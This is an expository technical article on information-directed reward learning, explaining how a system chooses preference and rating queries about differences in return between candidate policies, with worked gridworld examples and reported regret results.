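# Information-Directed Reward Learning: Asking Only About Policies That Could Still Be Best

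## Learning a reward function from a limited number of questions

Information-directed reward learning (IDRL) lets a computer system learn what a person wants by asking a small number of questions. It belongs to active reward learning, a branch of machine learning that grew out of a practical difficulty with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible, but somebody has to specify what earns reward. This is hard to do for a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table, for example. As Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions*, how fast the robot should move and how far it should keep from obstacles depend on the user.

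The usual remedy is to learn the reward function from human judgements. Judgements take time, so the system has to choose its questions carefully, and researchers disagree about which questions are worth asking. A system can try to learn the whole reward function, or it can ask only questions whose answers might still change its choice of behaviour. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduced IDRL, a method that takes the second approach.

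### States, policies and returns

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, what it is holding), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. There is also a distribution over starting states. A reward function $r$ attaches a number to each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

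$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t)\right]$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives the reward function $r$ and looks for the policy with the highest return. In reward learning, it must first estimate $r$ from a person's answers to questions. Lindner and colleagues assume that the system can easily try out actions, for instance in a simulator, and that only the person's answers are hard to get. Once the system has an estimate of $r$, it uses a planner, which is any algorithm that turns a reward function into a policy.

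It helps to split the return into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the person. The visitation vector $\mathbf{f}^{\pi}$ lists how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy visits each state. Put the rewards of the same states into a vector $\mathbf{r}$, and the return is the product of the two:

$$G(\pi)=\langle \mathbf{f}^{\pi},\mathbf{r}\rangle$$

A policy that visits one state twice and another once, with rewards of 3 and −1 and no discounting, has a return of 5. The difference in return between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is $\langle \mathbf{f}^{\pi}-\mathbf{f}^{\pi'},\mathbf{r}\rangle$, so a state that both policies visit equally often does not affect this difference, however large or uncertain its reward.

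Robotics papers usually represent the reward more compactly, as a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed or distance to the nearest car. A trajectory $\xi$ then has reward $R(\xi)=w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory. Learning the reward function means learning the weights $w$.

Reward learning is ultimately judged by the policy it produces. Regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the chosen one, both under the true reward. Researchers can compute regret in simulations because they write the true reward themselves and generate the answers from it. They can't compute it when a real person answers the questions, so studies instead ask people which final behaviour they prefer.

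### Questions, answers and beliefs

A query is one question that the system puts to the person. The person may rate a single state, rate a whole trajectory, or compare two trajectories and pick the better one. Lindner and colleagues fit all of these into one form, in which the answer is a weighted sum of state rewards plus noise:

$$y=\sum_j c_j\,r(s_j)+\varepsilon$$

A state rating has a single term with weight 1. A trajectory rating has weight 1 on every state along the trajectory. For a comparison, the weights are 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so that the answer is a noisy reading of the difference. (Real people say only which side they prefer, and the formula treats that yes-or-no reply as an approximation to the difference.)

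Comparisons are the most common kind of query because people find it hard to give precise ratings. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of watching a robot grasp an object and rating the grasp on a scale of 0 to 10. Few people could do this with any precision, but psychologists found long ago that people are fairly reliable at choosing between a small number of options. The drawback is that the answer to a two-way comparison carries little information, at most one bit.

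To learn from such answers, the system needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If two options have equal reward, each is chosen half the time. The better option is chosen 55% of the time if its reward is 0.2 higher, and 90% of the time if it is 2.2 higher. The formula depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to the reward of both options leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the method's statistics, that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

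Because answers are noisy and few, the system does not settle on one estimate of the reward. It keeps a Bayesian reward model. It begins with a prior distribution over reward functions and multiplies in the probability of each answer as it arrives:

$$P(w\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{k}P(y_k\mid q_k,w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ contains the queries $q_k$ and answers $y_k$ so far. The result is the reward posterior. Under the Bradley-Terry model it has no closed form, so programs represent it with a few hundred or a few thousand sampled weight vectors. With a Gaussian prior and the linear answers described above, the posterior stays Gaussian, so the system can compute it exactly.

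### Two rules for reducing uncertainty about the reward

Given a posterior, the system chooses its next query using an acquisition rule, a formula that scores the possible queries. Most work in this field compares new rules with one of two older ones, volume removal or information gain. Both are parameter-entropy rules, which reduce uncertainty about the reward function as a whole, whether or not that uncertainty affects behaviour.

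Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Think of the posterior as a heap of weight spread over the possible reward functions, one unit in total. When the person answers "A", each reward function keeps only the share of its weight equal to the probability that it gave to that answer. The rest disappears, and that loss is the volume removed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the rule as

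$$\max_{A,B}\;\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\succ B\mid w)],\;\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\succ A\mid w)]\,\big\}$$

For each pair, the inner minimum is the amount removed by the less helpful answer, and the outer maximum selects the pair for which that amount is largest. In a driving simulator, the rule reached the desired reward in fewer questions than methods that did not choose their queries, and Sadigh and colleagues then tested it with people.

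However, this measure can give a useless query the highest possible score. The average probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, so the smaller of the two losses can never exceed one half, and it reaches one half whenever the system expects a 50–50 split. A query that shows the same trajectory twice produces that split, so it gets the maximum score even though the system learns nothing from the answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved this for queries with any number of options. They explained that the method still works because the optimisation problem is hard enough that solvers get stuck at other, more useful queries before they find the useless one.

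Even when the two options differ, volume removal tends to pick pairs that people cannot tell apart. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and believes that any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Splitting the range in half rules out the most hypotheses, so the robot asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

The repair uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ measures how uncertain it is:

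$$H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin 0. The mutual information between two quantities, which this literature also calls information gain, is the average drop in the entropy of one on learning the other. It comes out the same in either direction:

$$I(w;y)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}_y[H(w\mid y)]=H(y)-\mathbb{E}_w[H(y\mid w)]$$

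The information-gain rule picks the query whose answer $y$ has the highest mutual information with the reward weights $w$. This mutual information is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward. It also equals the system's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the person's reward function, which is the person's own hesitation. The second form is easier to compute, since it needs only the probabilities of two answers under each sampled reward function, and it also shows why the rule works better.

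Half the reward functions in the posterior might favour A while the other half favour B. If the gap in reward is 0.2 either way, a person with any of these reward functions would choose their favourite 55% of the time, and the query's information gain is 1 − 0.993, or about 0.007 bits. If the gap is 2.2, the information gain is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives both queries a score of one half. A pair of identical trajectories has an information gain of zero, the lowest possible value.

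Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments, from a simple linear system to a robot arm that reaches among obstacles, using 100 random reward functions as simulated users. Information gain recovered the weights faster in all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. The researchers also tested both rules with 15 people in two of the simulations and 12 people with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in mixed order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every environment, and in the two simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

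The 2019 paper also included a proof that choosing one query at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) withdrew that claim in the longer journal version, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*. The proof assumes that the value of an extra question shrinks as answers accumulate, even when each question depends on the answers before it, and information gain does not have this property. Volume removal does have such a guarantee, but only for the amount of weight removed, which a useless query maximises. The case for information gain is therefore mainly empirical. Lindner and colleagues added to it when they tried volume removal in their own experiments and found that it often got stuck.

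Information gain is still the default in robotics. *CRED* (2026), which also varies the surroundings in which the two trajectories take place, describes information gain as the way active learning chooses comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the formula but work on the prior, because when a prior is built from careless demonstrations, the early questions are used to correct its errors.

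### Certainty that changes nothing

Both rules treat all uncertainty about the reward as worth removing, even though many different reward functions lead to the same best policy. Doubling all rewards, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) discusses. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. The rewards may look quite different afterwards, but the ranking of policies is the same.

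Skalse and colleagues conclude that a system that only needs an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the point for systems that infer rewards from demonstrations. The space of reward functions can be divided into regions, one for each best policy. A question that only narrows the posterior within a region uses up one of the limited number of questions without changing what the robot does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) criticize information gain on these grounds in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, because it gives a weight that matters on a handful of trajectories the same importance as one that matters everywhere.

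A decision-aware rule scores a question by how much the answer would help in choosing a policy. It considers only policies that are optimal under some reward function that is still plausible under the posterior. The case for such a rule is strongest when the environment is fixed, because information it ignores may matter in a new one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that buys flights for a user called Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. The best flight on offer during training is a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and the program can find it without knowing that she dislikes overnight flights. When the offers change, it buys her a cheap overnight ticket. A question comparing two flights that were both inferior in training would have prevented this.

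Lindner and colleagues illustrate that case with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid with walls. The grid contains a cherry, an apple, an ear of corn and a pear. The robot can make only four moves, and more food is always better, but it does not know how much the person likes each item and has to ask for ratings. Because of the walls, only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Without discounting, the visitation vectors are as follows.

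| Item | Apple route | Corn route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corn | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Pear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in return between the routes is the reward of the apple minus the reward of the corn. A rating of the cherry changes both estimated returns by the same amount, and a rating of the pear affects neither. Asking about the apple and the corn is therefore as useful for comparing the routes as asking about all four items.

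Suppose the four rewards are independent, each with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, as in the larger gridworlds in Lindner and colleagues' experiments. This prior allows negative rewards, which conflicts with "more food is always better", so we take the two routes as given. Suppose also that each rating has Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, a value chosen for illustration. One rating of an item then reduces the variance of its reward from 1 to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

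In a Gaussian model with equal noise on every answer, maximizing information gain about the reward means asking the question whose predicted answer has the largest variance. At the start, that variance is 1.1 for all four items, so each rating would provide ½ log₂ 11, or about 1.73 bits, and the rule ranks the apple and the pear equally. After an item is rated, the variance of a repeat answer falls to about 0.19, so the rule selects all the other items before repeating one. If ties are broken at random, rating both the apple and the corn takes 3.3 questions on average and four in the worst case.

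It would also keep asking questions for longer than it needs to. Bıyık and colleagues give a stopping rule for information gain, under which the system stops when the best remaining question is worth less than the person's effort in answering it. But after the apple and the corn have been rated, questions about the cherry and the pear would still provide 1.73 bits each. Unless the effort of answering is valued at more than that, the robot will ask about both, even though it will pick up the cherry in any case and cannot reach the pear.

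## Asking about the difference in return between two policies

A system that only needs to act well could aim its questions directly at the identity of the best policy. It would pick the query whose answer $y$ has the highest mutual information with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, given the answers $\mathcal{D}$ so far:

$$\max_{q}\; I(\pi^*;y\mid\mathcal{D})$$

Lindner and colleagues considered this rule and rejected it for two reasons. The first is that it takes too much computation, because the system would have to keep a probability for every policy that might be optimal, and even small environments have far too many. One of their test environments, a 10 × 10 grid with five actions in each cell, allows $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $8\times10^{69}$.

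The other reason is that the rule ignores the size of the difference in return. Suppose two policies are equally likely to be the better one. Finding out which is better then provides one bit of information, whether their returns typically differ by 0.01 or by 10. The rule therefore scores a question that settles the first case as highly as one that settles the second, although a wrong choice in the first case loses almost no return.

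IDRL limits computation by comparing only a small set of candidate policies, $\Pi_c$, which it builds by sampling reward functions from the posterior and planning for each one. To account for how much return would be lost by choosing the wrong policy, it chooses queries about the size of the difference in return between two policies.

### The two steps of the rule

Every reward function in the posterior gives each policy a return. Uncertainty about the reward therefore becomes uncertainty about the difference in return between any two policies. The first step of IDRL picks the two candidates for which this difference has the highest entropy:

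$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c}\;H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid\mathcal{D}\big)$$

Returns lie on a continuous scale, so this entropy is computed with an integral instead of the sum, and it rises as the distribution spreads out. The method therefore selects a pair of policies whose returns might differ by 10 in either direction before a pair whose returns might differ by only 0.01.

The food example has only two candidate policies, the apple route and the corn route, so the first step has only one pair to pick. Suppose we add a third candidate that collects the cherry and then stops. Its return differs from the apple route's only by the apple's reward, and from the corn route's only by the corn's reward. The difference in return between the apple and corn routes depends on both rewards, so it is the most uncertain of the three, and the first step picks that pair.

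The second step picks the query whose answer provides the most information about the chosen difference:

$$q^*\in\arg\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_c}\;I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y\mid\mathcal{D}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_c$ is the list of questions the system can ask. IDRL works with any such list. Lindner and colleagues used every possible question in their small environments. In larger ones, they took clips of behaviour from the current best policy, the candidate policies or a separate exploration policy.

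After the person answers, the system updates the posterior and repeats the two steps. When the questions run out or a convergence test is met, the planner computes a policy for the mean of the reward posterior. Because a return is linear in the rewards, the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected return. This policy does not have to be one of the candidates.

Only the first step accounts for how much return is at stake. Multiplying either quantity by a nonzero constant doesn't change their mutual information, so the second step would score a query that resolves a gap of 0.01 as highly as one that resolves a gap of 10. A rule that merged the steps by searching for the pair and query with the highest mutual information would have the same fault as the rule that Lindner and colleagues rejected.

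The second step could instead have scored questions by their information about the two returns themselves, but this would bring back questions that don't help choose between the routes. Both routes collect the cherry, so rating it gives information about both returns, while rating the apple gives information about only one. If the four rewards are independent and equally uncertain, adding up the information about each return gives the cherry twice the apple's score. Scoring the information about both returns jointly is better, but it still ranks the cherry, the apple and the corn equally. The cherry scores zero only when questions are scored by their information about the difference, because its reward cancels there.

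### The Gaussian case

Both steps are easy to compute when the reward posterior is Gaussian. Lindner and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a prior under which the rewards of any set of states are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel function sets the covariance between the rewards of any two states. In the 10 × 10 grid, the kernel is 1 for two cells with the same type of object and 0 otherwise, so a rating of one apple applies to every apple on the grid.

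Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the state rewards under the current posterior, and let $\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{f}^{\pi_1}-\mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}$ be the difference between the visitation vectors of the two policies. The difference in return is then $\Delta=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian, so

$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mu,\;\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}\big)$$

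The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance:

$$H(\Delta)=\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\;\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}\big)$$

Because the logarithm is increasing, the pair with the highest entropy is the one with the largest $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}$, so the first step only has to compute this quantity.

In the second step, the information gained from an answer $y$ is $H(\Delta)-H(\Delta\mid y)$. The first term is the same for every query, so the best query leaves $\Delta$ with the lowest entropy, and therefore the lowest variance, after the answer. In a Gaussian model, this remaining variance depends on the question but not on the answer, so the system can calculate it before asking.

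Neither step uses the mean of the difference, so the rule can select a pair of policies even when it is almost certain which one is better. Suppose the difference in return has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for one pair, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for another. The better policy in the first pair is five standard deviations ahead, while the second pair is still undecided. The first step nevertheless selects the first pair, because its variance is 4 and the other's is 1. IDRL relies on the candidate policy set to exclude policies that are this clearly worse.

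The person's replies affect later questions only by changing the candidate policies or the clips of behaviour that the system can ask about. If the candidates and the list of possible questions stayed fixed, the system could choose its whole series of questions in advance, because no reply affects any of the variances.

### Ratings and comparisons as linear reward queries

These formulas need a posterior that stays Gaussian after each answer. The weighted-sum answers described earlier meet this condition if their noise is Gaussian. Lindner and colleagues call questions with such answers linear reward queries. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a vector $\mathbf{c}$ with one weight per state fully describe each query. With the foods in the order cherry, apple, corn, pear, a rating of the apple has $\mathbf{c}=(0,1,0,0)$, a rating of the whole apple route has $(1,1,0,0)$, and a comparison of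 the apple with the corn has $(0,1,-1,0)$.

Ratings fit this form exactly. To fit yes-or-no comparisons into it, Lindner and colleagues adopt a model that Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause used in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020). It assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers state $a$ to state $b$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1+r(a)-r(b)}{2}$$

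The system records the reply as +1 if the person chooses $a$ and −1 if they choose $b$. If the reward of $a$ is 0.2 higher, the person chooses it 60% of the time, and the average reply is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average reply always equals the difference in reward, so each reply is a noisy measurement of that difference. The system treats the noise as Gaussian, although it isn't, because the reply has only two possible values. The rewards of two whole trajectories can differ by more than 1, so the designer has to scale them down first to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1.

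The standard rule for updating a Gaussian then gives the variance of the difference in return after a query with weights $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta\mid y)=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}-\frac{(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{c})^2}{\mathbf{c}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{c}+\sigma^2}$$

The fraction is the amount by which the answer reduces the variance of the difference in return, and IDRL picks the query that makes it largest. The denominator is the variance of the predicted answer, which is all the older information-gain rule maximizes when every answer has equal noise. The numerator is the squared covariance between the answer and the difference in return. It is zero for any query that is irrelevant to the choice between the two policies, however uncertain the answer is.

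Research on bandit problems, in which a learner uses noisy measurements to find the best of several options, had already produced similar formulas. The RAGE algorithm, from Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, allocates its measurements to minimize the largest variance of any difference between two surviving options. IDRL approximates this by choosing first a pair of policies and then a query, but the proof that RAGE needs close to the minimum number of measurements does not apply to IDRL. IDRL's choice of query is equivalent to maximizing the directed information gain of Kirschner and colleagues. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) recommends a directed measure because the undirected one reduces uncertainty regardless of which option is best.

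### The food example in numbers

The prior variance is again 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The visitation vectors of the apple and corn routes differ by $\mathbf{v}=(0,1,-1,0)$, so the difference in return starts with a variance of 2. The table shows the effect of asking a single question. Information is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The last column gives the chance that the robot picks the worse route if it chooses based on the answer.

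| Question | Variance left | Information about the difference | Information about the reward | Chance of picking the worse route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry, or the pear | 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 50% |
| Rate the apple, or the corn | 1.09 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 26% |
| Rate the whole apple route | 1.52 | 0.14 | 1.52 | 34% |
| Compare the cherry with the pear | 2 | 0 | 1.52 | 50% |
| Compare the apple with the corn | 0.095 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 7% |

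The apple's rating has variance 1.1 and covariance 1 with the difference in return, so it lowers the variance of the difference by 1/1.1, or 0.91, from 2 to 1.09. This gives $\tfrac12\ln(2/1.09)$, or 0.30 nats, of information about the difference. The answer to the comparison of the apple with the corn has variance 2.1 and covariance 2 with the difference, so it lowers the variance by 4/2.1, or 1.905, from 2 to about 0.095.

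As before, the information-gain rule gives all single ratings the same score. It also gives the same score to the best comparison in the table and to the comparison of the cherry with the pear, even though the robot still has to guess after the latter.

It ranks the second and third rows in the wrong order for this choice. Rating the whole apple route gives more information about the reward than rating the apple alone, because the route includes two unknown foods. But the rating combines the two, so the robot cannot tell how much of a good score is due to the cherry. For choosing a route, uncertainty about the cherry acts as extra noise, which makes rating the whole route less than half as useful as rating the apple.

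In every row, the answer gives at most as much information about the difference as about the reward. Kirschner and colleagues prove that this always holds in a linear Gaussian model, since an answer cannot be more informative about one direction than about the whole set of unknowns. The two amounts are equal for the comparison of the apple with the corn, because everything that answer reveals about the reward concerns the difference between the routes.

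That comparison provides 1.52 nats, or about 2.2 bits, if the person says how much better one food is. A yes-or-no reply can provide at most one bit. In the model of Kirschner and colleagues, the noise on a yes-or-no reply has a variance close to 1 when the two options are similar. With noise of variance 1, the comparison would leave a variance of 0.67 and provide 0.55 nats, and the robot would pick the worse route 20% of the time. This estimate is rough because the model requires rewards between 0 and 1, and the example's rewards can fall outside that range. By this estimate, the comparison is still better than a single rating, even though the rating has much less noise.

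If the robot can only ask for ratings, it needs two. The first, for example of the apple, provides 0.30 nats of information about the difference. The second, of the corn, provides 0.90 nats, because once the apple's reward is nearly known, most of the remaining uncertainty about the difference comes from the corn. After both ratings, the difference has a variance of 0.18, and the robot has a 10% chance of picking the worse route. In a Gaussian model, earlier answers can make a question more valuable under IDRL, whereas they can only make it less valuable under the information-gain rule. Since IDRL looks just one question ahead, it may undervalue questions that are useful mainly in combination.

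After the apple and the corn have each been rated once, the most informative next step is to rate either one again, which would add 0.14 nats of information. Rating the cherry or the pear would still add none. When even the most informative rating left would add little, that can be a signal to stop asking.

They would not stay at zero if the rewards of the foods were correlated. Suppose the robot expects people who like pears to like apples too, with a correlation of 0.8, and expects no link between pears and corn. Rating the pear at the start would then cut the variance of the difference from 2 to 1.42, although neither route passes the pear. IDRL can therefore pick questions about states that no candidate visits, if the kernel correlates them with states where the candidates differ.

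### A version for neural networks

A Gaussian process needs a kernel that suits the task, and this is hard to supply for a robot with many joints. For simulated robots that learn from yes-or-no comparisons of short clips, Lindner and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a neural network with two layers of 64 hidden units. The network takes the robot's observation $o$ and action $a$ and outputs a reward. Its last layer is linear:

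$$r(o,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(o,a)$$

The vector $\phi(o,a)$ contains features that the network learns, and $\theta$ contains the weights of the last layer. Training fits both to the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry model. The system then holds the features fixed and treats only $\theta$ as uncertain. This reduces the problem to Bayesian logistic regression, which has far fewer unknowns than the full network.

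The posterior of a logistic regression is not Gaussian, so a further approximation is necessary. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights $\hat\theta$, measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that point, and substitutes the Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature:

$$P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,H^{-1}),\qquad H=-\nabla^2\log P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}$$

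In *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lindner (2023) calls this technique basic but convenient, since it makes entropy and information gain about as easy to compute as in a Gaussian process.

Both steps of IDRL work as before, with $H^{-1}$ in place of $\Sigma$. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ becomes the difference between the features that two policies accumulate on average, which the system estimates by running each policy in the simulator. The first step picks the two candidate policies with the largest $\mathbf{v}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{v}$. For each possible comparison, the second step adds to $H$ the curvature that an answer would contribute and calculates how much variance would be left.

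For logistic regression the result has a simple form. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the summed features of one clip minus those of the other, and let $p$ be the probability, at $\hat\theta$, that the person prefers the first clip. An answer adds $p(1-p)\,\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^{\top}$ to $H$, whichever clip the person chooses, and this lowers the variance of the difference in return by

$$\frac{(\mathbf{v}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{d})^2}{\mathbf{d}^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{d}+\dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}$$

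This is the formula for linear reward queries with a noise variance of $1/(p(1-p))$. The variance is 4 when the network predicts an even split and about 11 when it predicts 90 to 10, so comparisons with a predictable outcome score lower, other things equal. A pair of identical clips has $\mathbf{d}=0$ and scores zero.

This version models uncertainty only in the last layer. If the network has not learned a feature that separates good behaviour from bad, the posterior over $\theta$ will not reflect that omission, and it may show little uncertainty about a wrong estimate of the difference in return. Retraining the features as new answers arrive may correct this.

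The system also asks its questions in batches. It ranks all available comparisons by how much variance each would leave and asks the best few together, without checking whether they overlap. Several comparisons in a batch may therefore resolve the same uncertainty. The one-at-a-time version avoids this by updating the posterior after every answer.

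## Where the candidate policies come from, and what a missing one costs

IDRL compares only the policies in its candidate set, so its choice of questions depends heavily on what that set contains. Lindner and colleagues build the set by Thompson sampling. The system draws a reward function at random from the reward posterior, plans as if that function were the true one, and adds the resulting policy to the set. It does this five times in most of their experiments, and it replaces the whole set after every answer.

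If the planner always finds the best policy for the reward function it receives, the chance of drawing a particular policy equals the posterior probability $p$ that this policy is the best one. After $N$ draws, the chance that the set contains it is

$$P(\pi\in\Pi_c)=1-(1-p)^N$$

The system gets this sample of policies without listing every possible policy or calculating any of their probabilities. Each draw takes one run of the planner.

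Several draws can produce the same policy. In the food example, the apple route and the corn route are equally likely to be best at the start. Five draws all produce the same route one time in 16, and three draws do so one time in four. When this happens, the set contains a single policy, so there is no difference in return to ask about and every question scores zero. A system that stopped once it was certain about all the differences within its set would then stop before asking anything.

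### Keeping questions on plausible policies

When the posterior is Gaussian, the first step of IDRL ignores the mean difference in return, so only the candidate set reflects which policy has the higher mean return.

Suppose the apple route also passes an item that the robot already knows to be worth 3. The difference in return between the two routes still has a variance of 2, but its mean is now 3. The corn route is better only if the difference falls more than 2.12 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of 1.7%. The table shows how the corn route drops out of the set as the known item becomes more valuable.

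| Lead of the apple route | Variance of the difference | Chance that one draw gives the corn route | Chance that the corn route is among five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 97% |
| 1 | 2 | 24% | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 8% | 34% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.7% | 8% |

The first step would give this pair the same score in all four rows. But in the last row, the set usually doesn't contain the pair, so the robot asks about something else.

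This protection fails when the set is out of date. Suppose the corn route entered the set before the robot found out about the item worth 3, and the system has not drawn a new set since. Suppose the set also contains a longer version of the apple route that picks up the pear. The robot only has to decide whether the pear is worth the detour. A fresh set would usually contain just the two versions of the apple route, and the robot would ask for a rating of the pear.

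With the old set, the most uncertain pair is the corn route and the longer apple route. They differ in the apple, the corn and the pear, so the difference in their returns has a variance of 3. Ratings of these three items are equally informative about that difference. If the robot breaks ties at random, it asks one needless question on average, and at most two, before it asks about the pear. The waste is limited because each answer lowers the variance of the pair. But a set with many outdated policies contains many such pairs, and a system that can ask only 20 questions has too few to work through them.

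### What happens when a good policy is missing

A small set can also leave out a policy that could be best. A policy with a 10% chance of being best is missing from five draws with probability 0.59, and from three draws with probability 0.73. To bring that risk below 5%, the system would have to make 29 draws and run the planner once for each.

Drawing new sets reduces this risk too. If the policy's chance stays at 10% on each draw and the system draws 20 sets of five, the probability that the policy never appears is less than 1 in 30,000, compared with 59% if the system keeps its first set. A brief appearance may not be enough, though, because the first step still has to select the policy for a comparison.

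Lindner and colleagues justify asking about differences between the candidate policies by assuming that the set of candidates contains an optimal policy. Under that assumption, resolving all uncertainty about those differences is enough to identify which policy to choose. Without it, a policy outside the set could still be better than the best candidate.

Suppose a gap in the walls of the original grid opens a third route, which collects the cherry and the pear. The three routes are then equally likely to be best, and five draws miss the pear route 13% of the time. If that happens, the robot asks about the apple and the corn. If the person rates them at 0.9 and −0.5, with the noise variance of 0.1 used before, the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the apple route is better than the corn route. But it has learned nothing about the pear, and there is still a 22% chance that the pear route is better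 than the apple route. A new set of five draws would include the pear route about 70% of the time, and the robot could then ask about the pear.

The robot can still end up taking the missing route, because the planner uses the mean reward at the end and is not limited to the candidates. If the person had rated the apple at −0.6 and the corn at −1, both would have a negative expected reward while the pear's would still be 0, so the planner would choose the pear route. In the earlier case, with the apple rated at 0.9, the planner chooses the apple route. That is the right choice given what the robot knows, but one more question could have led to a better one.

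### How often to draw a new set

Planning for every draw takes a lot of computation, so Lindner and colleagues measured the effect of updating the candidates less often. They simulated two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", in a corridor of 13 cells. Each robot had to move to a goal cell and stop there. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The reward depended on the robot's velocity in each cell, described by 39 features in all. Each method could ask 20 questions.

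| Method | Regret, Swimmer-Corridor | Regret, Ant-Corridor | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 | about 40 hours |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 | not reported |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 | not reported |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 | about 20 hours (Swimmer), 10 hours (Ant) |
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
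| Expected improvement (seeks the clips with the highest rating) | 12.0 | 17.5 | 2–3 hours |

The regrets have margins of error between 0.5 and 1. For the swimmer, four updates work about as well as 20, since the 0.4 difference in regret is within those margins. For the ant, regret more than doubles when the updates drop from 20 to four. With a single update at the beginning, regret is three times as high as with 20 updates for the swimmer, and more than five times as high for the ant.

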